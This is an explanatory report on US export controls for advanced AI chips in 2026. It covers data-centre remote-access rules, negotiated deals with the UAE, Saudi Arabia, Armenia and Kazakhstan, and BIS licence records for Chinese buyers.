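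Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a licence under this part of the rule, provided that the exporter reports to BIS each month. The report identifies:

- every party to the deal, its role and the headquarters of its parent companies;
- the final destination and any other end users;
- the product, its TPP and the quantity;
- the date of each shipment or transfer.

Suppose an American and a Malaysian cloud company build identical data centres in Johor, with the same security and the same kinds of customers. The American company's supplier can ship now and file a report later, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to wait for a licence. This difference is consistent under the definition used earlier, because the rule states it openly. The parent company's nationality may even be a sensible proxy, since US authorities can reach an American parent much more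 easily than a Malaysian one. But it is still a proxy, and the Malaysian company can't overcome it by having better security.

The exemption also "does not displace other export controls", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), so an American company with Chinese customers can still need a licence. The article also mentioned recent comments by the president about possible restrictions on US companies' data centres abroad, though it was unclear what policy might follow.

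The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to an individual licence, have no stated role in this decision. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

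The November rule affects the five countries' chip designers as well as their buyers. The factories that make and package advanced chips must presume that a design is for a controlled data-centre chip unless certain conditions are met. Designers in the five countries, and in D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, can no longer rebut this presumption unless BIS has approved or authorised them. Holland & Knight pointed out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised" either, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

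### D:1 and D:4 countries, the UAE and everyone else

The November rule brought back the licence requirements that applied to D:1 and D:4 countries before the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster described. Countries that are also in A:5 or A:6 are exempt. The 2023 presumption of approval probably came back too, but BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention it.

If it did come back, the ranking of countries would be odd. Officials would start out leaning towards approval for an applicant in a D:1 country, despite the security concern, but not for one in Singapore, which is on the November list only because of diversion. Applicants experience the two lists as a single ranking, although they were made for different reasons. BIS may have based the November list on where it thought chips were being diverted, while the Country Groups may reflect older concerns about weapons.

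BIS (2026) moved the UAE into A:5 in July, which would normally free it from the licence requirement for D:4 countries. But Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the UAE in the November rule, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities. Greenberg Traurig says the July rule treats the UAE separately. The two accounts are compatible, and together they mean that only pre-approved companies in the UAE can buy without a licence.

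Neither firm says how BIS will review applications from those other companies. It might apply the EAR's case-by-case test of how an export would affect a region's military balance, which was the fallback policy in June 2026. That test suits missiles better than cloud computing, and BIS may well have written a separate policy for the UAE. An Emirati company without pre-approval needs a licence, but it can't tell from these summaries whether BIS is inclined to grant one.

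The US requires no licence based on destination for exports to most other countries, including most of its close allies. A Japanese or British university can buy B200s without asking BIS, as long as it is not buying them for a company from a D:5 country or Macau and does not rent too much computing power to such a company.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The new control on data centres applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch counted 22 countries in D:5, according to The Vanguard USA, and China has the most demand for rented chips among them.

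What counts is the computing power that these companies can use, and not the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold:

700 × 15,824 ≈ 11.1 million TPP.

If it rents out 1,000, it goes above:

1,000 × 15,824 ≈ 15.8 million TPP.

Reaching the threshold takes about 758 H100s but only 334 B200s. As chips get faster, a fixed TPP threshold will cover smaller and smaller clusters.

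Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several sites if those sites are "linked data centers", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The rule adds up the capacity of linked sites, so if two of them each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the control applies. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest, and named the threshold and the method for adding up capacity as key issues for public comment. It would help if BIS clarified whether an operator must also add up the capacity used by unrelated Chinese customers, since the introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another.

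The control also covers indirect customers. If a data centre rents chips to a British company that is training a model for a Chinese company, the control applies to that access, so the operator may need to know who its customers' customers are.

A licence application under this control gets case-by-case review, but BIS treats some rentals as though the Chinese company were buying the chips. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), the rule clarifies that a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is its exclusive or primary user. That puts the export under the older control on Chinese-owned companies, which has no minimum quantity and carries a presumption of denial. For a cloud company in Japan with one Chinese customer, the result is presumably as follows:

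| How the Chinese customer uses the chips | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It is the main or only user, whatever the number | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| It shares them with others and can use more than 12 million TPP | Licence needed, case by case |
| It shares them with others and can use less than that | No licence under this control |

Whether a customer counts as a primary user or a large shared user could therefore decide the case. A Chinese company that rents 100 dedicated servers could face a stricter policy than one that draws far more computing power from a shared pool. Steptoe doubted whether operators could keep renting whole "bare-metal" servers to Chinese customers.

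The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", if the related reports are made. The term covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it makes recommendations. BIS justifies the exemption by saying that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but the same chips can also train other models, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the customer runs.

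### What exporters and operators have to check

The control on data centres depends on what the exporter knows. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. The exporter must also warn the recipient that a later change of use could require a licence.

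That warning matters because the control continues after delivery. A data centre might buy its chips for European customers and take on a large Chinese customer two years later. The rule treats the change as a new transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. The control also covers US chips built into a foreign-made server, even though the EAR usually makes an allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content.

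BIS describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", but lawyers dispute how much of it is new. According to an analysis in National Law Review, BIS's position is that exporting chips to serve Chinese cloud customers abroad has been unlawful since 2023, because such chips were already "for" a Chinese company. WilmerHale pointed to earlier BIS advice that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale took as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legal authority. Both are hard to reconcile with the view that the law had always covered such services. Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

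This dispute complicates the transition for data centres that were already providing this much computing power before publication. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying means telling BIS about an arrangement that it may regard as a past violation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also found it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Firms in the CSIS survey reported median waits of 135 days or more, so an operator who applied on the first day could still miss the deadline because of BIS's backlog. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

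The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported that by early December, banks were trying to apply these rules to real projects. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, had arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia-powered equipment but had not drawn on it. Its lenders wanted to know whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia and whether customers could use them remotely. Nvidia is one of the companies developing Zankore, but that alone doesn't qualify Zankore for the US exemption, which depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

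Lenders were also asking whether PaleBlueDot, a California company, needed a licence for a data centre in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The control on data centres can still apply even though South Korea is a favoured destination and PaleBlueDot is American. The company was seeking about $600 million, enough to buy many times the threshold of 758 H100s. The need for a licence may depend on whether Xiaohongshu is the primary user of the chips, and on whether it uses them only to recommend posts or also to generate them.

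## What terms have individual governments negotiated?

Several governments have obtained better terms for their companies than the general rules offer. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gained the most. In late 2023 its companies could hardly buy advanced AI chips, but since July 2026 its main AI company, G42, has been able to buy any number without a licence. Saudi Arabia, Armenia and Kazakhstan have secured large licences for particular companies, and Vietnam says it has a promise from President Trump. Successes are more likely to become public than refusals, because BIS keeps applications confidential and governments have little reason to announce that their companies were turned down.

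### How licences became part of agreements

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE because both had close technology ties with Chinese firms, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. BIS's formal policy was to presume approval for most countries in their position. The bar therefore probably came from how officials handled applications, and a new administration could lift it without changing a regulation.

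In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, just before companies had to comply with it. The rule had set country quotas, and without them the number of chips a country could have was open to negotiation. The administration then announced large chip deals during Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed many of the terms, and perhaps had not settled them.

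An agreement between governments doesn't authorise any shipment, so the exporter must still apply to BIS unless BIS changes the rules. But foreign policy is one of the legal grounds for a licensing decision, so a government can help its companies by offering Washington something unrelated to how safe those companies are. According to *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026), US officials call this "chip diplomacy". Licences suit it because the US government can grant, expand or delay them without passing a law or spending money. The paper compares them to visas.

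### The UAE: from framework to first deliveries

The UAE and the United States signed a framework on AI cooperation in May 2025. It included a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In return, the UAE promised matching investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Press reports at the time put the planned volume at 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies' data centres in the UAE. G42 alone stood to get far more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

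The Commerce Department reportedly held back the licences until the UAE had made firm plans for its promised investment. In November 2025 it approved exports by Microsoft to the UAE, and on 19 November it announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. G42's maximum was 7 per cent of the reported annual supply for the whole UAE.

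The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't list them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were unsettled when the department announced the decision.

To qualify, G42 replaced Chinese-developed systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025), which summarised a CNBC report. The UAE also signed an assurance agreement with the US government, which led G42's cloud unit, Core42, to design what it calls a regulated technology environment. This environment physically protects the systems against diversion and controls who can use them remotely. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi,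 described the arrangement in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to go further. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 would track its chips cryptographically and verify end users, and that American officials would be able to see whether anyone was misusing its clusters. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, reported that Helberg called this a possible model for other large companies. Helberg also stressed that it was voluntary, and at that stage it was still a plan.

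In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first Nvidia shipments had arrived, a year after the framework and six months after the approval for G42.

### The July 2026 rule

Two months later, BIS removed the need for most of these licences. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. It moved the UAE from two groups of countries of concern, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles), to A:5, which includes the closest US allies.

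Despite the UAE's move to Country Group A:5, BIS kept a licence requirement for AI chips going there but exempted a list of approved recipients. The law firm Covington explained that, for the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had told its staff not to enforce. The November 2026 rule has since given the UAE's requirement its own legal basis.

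Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a licence exception for sensitive goods other than AI chips, including some military items and satellites.

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence? | Can use STA? | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
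| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
| All other companies | No, but they can apply for approval | No, but they can apply for approval | – |

Approval as a government agency doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser and any middlemen don't have to be. Approval also doesn't override separate controls on end uses and end users, such as those on sales to Chinese-owned companies.

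A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no stated role. If Commerce meets the deadline, an Emirati company could get standing approval in less time than many exporters wait for a single licence.

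BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and estimated the saving at $950, counting only the time exporters spend filling in the forms. G42 and the American companies benefit more from being able to order chips without waiting for BIS or accepting a volume limit.

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade. The UAE was a major US defence partner and the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and it had over $1 trillion invested in the United States. It had also supported the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and its cooperation with the BIS officer stationed there, the only reasons that bear directly on whether chips might reach China. According to BIS's *Department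 of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE had also reaffirmed its promise to match its AI projects with investment in the United States.

The U.S. war in Iran seems to have changed the outcome for the U.A.E., whose officials had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration. After the war began, they went directly to the White House and pointed out that India had received better export status after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted, they "met with a more favorable reception" this time.

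The rule also removed a means of enforcing security standards. BIS had imposed security conditions through the licences for earlier shipments, so G42 could now buy new chips without those conditions. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, warned that limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres would lapse for the same reason. In July, before their article appeared, Al Kaissi had said that Core42 would keep its safeguards anyway, and that it "makes no sense" to think it would relax them. He may be right, since G42 needs to stay on good terms with Washington. But safeguards on the new chips would be voluntary, and Core42 could change them at any time, whereas breaking a licence condition violates the EAR.

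The November 2026 rule partly addresses the concern about remote access. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) described it as closing the loophole that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia computing power in third countries. However, Chinese companies can still share chips in Abu Dhabi if they stay below the rule's threshold.

### Must G42 become an American company?

The approval for G42 and Core42 runs out on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, but the rule's introduction and the regulation itself differ on what happens then. According to the introduction, the two companies must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. Under the regulation, which doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

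The difference could matter if G42 becomes an American company in March 2027. The introduction implies that its approval would continue, and Covington reads the rule that way. But under the regulation, G42 would still need a notice from BIS. An American headquarters isn't enough, because American companies in the UAE also have to be on the list.

The rule doesn't define a US company either. Becoming one could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or placing the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that American export control specialists had never seen such a clause and didn't know how seriously to take it.

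The Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials had told the US government that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. By September 2026 G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In November it told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

A sale would deprive G42 of one of its selling points. It offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal control. As an American company, G42 would have to hand over data stored anywhere in the world if US law enforcement had a warrant. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

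BIS may have set the deadline to check G42's conduct before giving it permanent approval, or to extract more investment or a US government stake in the company, like the one the administration has taken in Intel. The clause's wording fits each of these purposes equally well. The UAE also has some leverage, since Microsoft is an investor in G42 and Emirati money helps fund Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

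### Saudi Arabia

Humain received approval in November 2025 for the same quantity of chips as G42, on the same day and with the same published conditions. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. He was visiting Washington at the time, and during the visit Saudi Arabia raised its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

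Neither side disclosed the safeguards that Humain accepted, so it isn't publicly known whether the company had to remove Chinese equipment or staff, as G42 did. Both Gulf states had to agree to explicit limits on Chinese access to the technology to get licences, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб*, a Russian-language article that summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

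Humain received its first chips before the end of 2025, months before the UAE announced its first delivery. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reported the shipment and Humain's plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gave a lower figure of 400,000 chips over four years. Even on the lower figure, the approved quantity is less than 9 per cent of what Humain expects to need.

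By September 2026 Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems and had AMD chips in operation too, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October it announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips:

- about 6,000 B300s from late 2026, for Humain's own cloud customers;
- about 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027, mostly for an American client whose name it did not disclose.

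It is unclear whether the 2025 approval is large enough to cover any of these. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) noted that both Gulf states still depended on US approvals for advanced chips.

In July 2026 no other state in the Middle East had the UAE's new status. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* named Saudi Arabia and Israel among those without it. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, so its companies, which were on equal terms with the UAE's in November 2025, now face very different ones. The difference also affects American companies. Amazon's cloud business plans to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, for which its suppliers presumably need licences, but it could install the same chips in Abu Dhabi without any.

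### Armenia and Kazakhstan

American negotiators had offered Armenia wider approval for chip purchases to help secure its peace agreement with Azerbaijan, according to people involved in the talks who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Constantin reported their account in September 2026. The United States and Armenia signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors on 8 August 2025, the same day that Trump hosted the Armenian and Azerbaijani leaders at the White House to settle their decades-long conflict.

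The buyer is Firebird, a San Francisco start-up. In February 2026, while Vice President JD Vance was visiting Yerevan, Firebird announced US licences for another 41,000 GB300s, ServerNews reported in *Армения получит ещё 41 тыс. NVIDIA GB300 для ИИ ЦОД Firebird*. Its data centre opened in August with 15 megawatts of capacity, and Firebird planned to expand it to 300 megawatts and 70,000 chips by the end of 2027.

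By September, Firebird had clearance for more than twice as many chips as Humain, though Humain is far richer. There may be a security reason, since Firebird is American and has set aside only a fifth of its capacity for local users, with much of the rest intended for foreign companies, including American ones. But the Biden administration had worried about American technology reaching Russia through Armenia, and during its term it took more than a year to get permission for 64 H100s there.

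Kazakhstan's case also involves Firebird, which in autumn 2026 obtained a licence for 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for a data centre that it is building with the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom. Nvidia had signed a $2 billion memorandum with the country in November 2025, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to the United States. It was one of about 30 agreements worth $17.2 billion in total, alongside a letter of intent for 18 Boeing airliners, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, Kazakistan ile 2 milyar dolarlık yapay zeka anlaşması imzaladı*, in Turkish.

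The United States accepted closer ties with China in Kazakhstan than it had in the Gulf, at least at government level. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains, and WAICO, a Chinese initiative. A draft State Department note had reportedly said WAICO members could not take part in Pax Silica. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said Central Asian countries could work with any state on AI infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Firebird.ai gets license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan*. The licence may restrict Chinese access to the data centre itself, but its terms are unpublished.

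### Vietnam, Qatar and India

Vietnam has so far reported only a promise from Trump. After he met the Vietnamese leader, To Lam, in February 2026, Vietnam's government said that Trump would tell US agencies to remove the country from the "strategic export control list". AFP's *Trump says US to remove Vietnam from tech export control list* (2026) reported that Vietnamese airlines had announced nearly $37 billion in purchases from American aerospace companies that week. Mint's *Donald Trump to allow Vietnam to access restricted technology* reported that Hanoi gave no details of the restrictions involved. Vietnam is in Country Group D:1, so removing it from that group would probably end its destination-based licence requirement for AI chips.

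Qatar was the second stop on Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, but it was unclear what Qatar would get because so many terms of the tour's chip deals were undisclosed. India had less need of a deal because it was already in Country Group A:5, which is why Emirati officials used it as a precedent.

### The terms side by side

| | UAE (G42) | Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Armenia (Firebird) | Kazakhstan (Firebird) |
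|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in 2025; unlimited since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | About 70,000 chips, including 41,000 GB300s approved in 2026 | 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips |
| Security standards | "Rigorous" but unpublished in 2025; partly voluntary since July 2026 | "Rigorous" but unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Investment and politics | $1.4 trillion pledge, matching AI investment, support in the Iran war | $1 trillion pledge | Peace agreement with Azerbaijan | $17.2 billion in business deals, membership of Pax Silica |
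| Limits on Chinese suppliers and users | G42 removed Chinese systems, staff and holdings; limits on Chinese access | Limits on Chinese access; supplier terms unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Monitoring | Reports to BIS under the 2025 approval; G42's own tracking plan | Reports to BIS | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The chip volumes and political terms of each deal are mostly public, since both governments want credit for them, but the security terms are mostly secret. The deals may therefore look more political than they are, because any of the approvals could have come with strict security conditions. A government hoping for a similar deal can see what others paid or promised, but not what security standard they met.

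Larger investment pledges have not reliably brought more chips. Saudi Arabia pledged $1 trillion and got a licence for half as many chips as Firebird got for Armenia. The pledges also cover many years and industries, and governments can count investments they would have made anyway. The UAE's promise to match its own AI projects with American ones is easier to check for anyone who can see the accounts.

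### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. It supports exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips with other data-centre equipment, models and software. As Morgan Lewis pointed out, the order requires these packages to comply with export controls and with policies on end users. A group of companies that wins support for a project in Riyadh must therefore still get a licence for the chips.

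The programme could help an application indirectly, because Commerce both promotes these exports and decides whether to license them. Officials may find it awkward to refuse a project that their own department has backed. When Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said that it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology to both countries and to other partners, but it did not promise to approve any.

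The United States has no general scheme setting out how governments can earn better treatment. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rules instead. Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to be the template if the United States gave similar treatment to other Gulf states or strategic partners.

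### The case for tailored deals, and against them

The best argument for tailored deals is that they can change how a buyer behaves, because a government that expects to keep negotiating has a reason to address American concerns. G42 gave up its Chinese systems and holdings, which a worldwide rule could hardly have required of one named company. Helberg told the House committee that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China.

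The stricter approach also had drawbacks. When the Biden administration held back chips from the Gulf, Chinese firms offered AI platforms there with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. According to *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, it is fair to question how well that approach had worked, but hard to see how so much powerful technology would make the region more stable. The Gulf offers customers to US chipmakers, and money and energy to US AI companies.

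Critics object that a government's favours to Washington are weak evidence that its data centres are secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said of the July rule that the UAE had been "a great partner with Iran", but that this didn't show it could keep a data centre secure. Leber and colleagues add that the UAE made no new security commitments in exchange for the upgrade and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia, which would mean that it received its biggest concession on chips mostly for unrelated reasons.

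If Commerce's delay in issuing licences in 2025 was meant to get firm investment plans, then investment also affected when the chips could ship, regardless of their security. That doesn't prove that an unsafe buyer can get approval by investing, since G42 had also made changes to satisfy the US government.

In a December 2025 letter, two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, criticised the Gulf approvals over both countries' human rights records and ties to China, Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reported. The July rule drew a more serious charge, that the president's family had a financial interest in the relationship. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, joined other investors in a deal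 to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started, for $500 million. Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that MGX, the firm whose applications BIS promised to review favourably, had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment.

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told Kessler at a hearing that it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or with executives of World Liberty Financial, and called the upgrade one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The payments are documented, but they don't show why BIS changed the rule, and the war with Iran could plausibly explain the change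 on its own. A published security standard would have made the suspicion easier to dispel, because outsiders could have checked whether G42 met it.

Such deals may also not last. Leber and colleagues think the UAE's new status could be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or a new administration takes office in Washington. Firebird's customers in Armenia face a similar risk because the peace agreement was only preliminary, and neither government has said publicly what would happen to the chip licences if it failed.

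## Are similar applications treated alike?

Some governments have negotiated better terms for their companies, but most exporters simply file an application. Outsiders have trouble judging whether officials treat those applications alike because BIS normally keeps them confidential. The best evidence is a set of records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026, covering applications to sell AI chips to Chinese companies. The records allow a fairly good comparison of one Chinese buyer with another, but they are little help in comparing countries because they leave out applications for Saudi, Emirati or Malaysian-owned buyers.

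### The November 2026 records

Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and at least one other supplier sought licences for 3,444,160 chips in 54 applications. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD*, a Russian article on the records, breaks the applications down by their status on 11 May:

| Status | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 21 |
| Returned without action | 9 |
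| Pending | 23 |
| Denied | 1 |

The 21 approvals covered 879,868 chips, all of them Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs. Whether that makes BIS strict or lenient depends on the measure:

| Measure | Calculation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested | 879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 | 25.5% |
| All applications | 21 ÷ 54 | 39% |
| Applications no longer pending | 21 ÷ 31 | 68% |
| Approve-or-deny decisions | 21 ÷ 22 | 95% |

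The 95 per cent rate leaves out 32 of the 54 applications, and one more denial would have lowered it to 91 per cent. The 25.5 per cent rate counts chips in pending applications as if BIS had refused them. If BIS approved all 23 pending applications, its approval rate for all applications would rise to 81 per cent. If it denied them all, its approval rate for approve-or-deny decisions would fall to 47 per cent.

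These rates cover approvals, and very few chips had been shipped. Exporters had shipped none of the approved chips by 11 May. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. The Chinese government let its companies buy few of the chips, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

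Press coverage sometimes confused the number of chips requested with the number approved. A subheading in Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* gives more than 3.4 million as the number the Commerce Department approved, but according to the article itself, that was the number requested.

### The returned applications

Five of the nine returned applications were for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Nvidia wanted to send more than 1.1 million chips there, about a third of all the chips in the records, to units of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud. One application, for a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia, was for 508,000 chips.

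Some accounts state or imply that these applications were refused. The Russian article's subheading says Nvidia's largest requests failed to win approval, though its text correctly lists the five applications as returned. Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, repeated a CNBC report that BIS had shared "approved and rejected" applications with Congress. That description omits the 32 applications that were neither, and BIS had denied only one.

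ByteDance got no chips in Malaysia either way, but Nvidia can appeal only a denial. BIS may have returned the five applications because Nvidia withdrew them or because documents were missing. If Nvidia withdrew them after learning that BIS would deny them, they were effectively denials. If all nine returns were like that, the 68 per cent rate would reflect BIS's attitude better than the 95 per cent rate.

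BIS also returns applications when a shipment needs no licence. That is unlikely to be why it returned Nvidia's, although the rules were confused at the time. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* suggested that Chinese-owned companies in places like Malaysia might have been receiving chips for almost a year before BIS's guidance of 31 May. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. So Nvidia was applying for licences that some other sellers may have thought they didn't need.

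### The 75,000-chip pattern

The approvals for the largest Chinese buyers look remarkably alike. Hindustan Times broke several of them down by supplier:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |

Six of the approvals were for 75,000 chips each, and together they make up just over half of all the chips that BIS approved. For smaller buyers, BIS approved smaller and less regular amounts: 43,000 for Baidu, 8,260 for the carmaker Li Auto, 4,800 for Great Wall Motor and 4,000 for BYD.

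The obvious explanation is a limit of 75,000 chips for each supplier and buyer. The best evidence in the records that BIS treats similar applications alike is that a social media company, a games company, an online retailer and a ride-hailing company all seem to have been held to this limit. But the January rule caps only total sales to China and doesn't mention individual buyers, so an exporter could not have learned from it that a request for 75,000 chips had a good chance of approval and one for 200,000 did not.

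The choice of measure also affects whether Alibaba seems to have been treated unfairly. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested, or 8 per cent. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. But Alibaba got the same number of Nvidia chips as Tencent. Tencent's suppliers may have known about the limit when they applied, or cut their requests after officials told them.

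If there is a limit, it's an odd one. It applies to each supplier separately, so a buyer with two suppliers can get twice as much as a buyer with one. If the purpose is to limit how much computing power any one Chinese company has, it would make more sense to count all its chips together. The limit also counts chips rather than performance:

75,000 H200s × 15,824 ≈ 1.19 billion TPP

75,000 MI325Xs × 20,912 ≈ 1.57 billion TPP

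A buyer licensed to buy 75,000 AMD chips can get about a third more computing power than one licensed to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, at least by the measure that BIS uses everywhere else.

### Military companies and "low" risk

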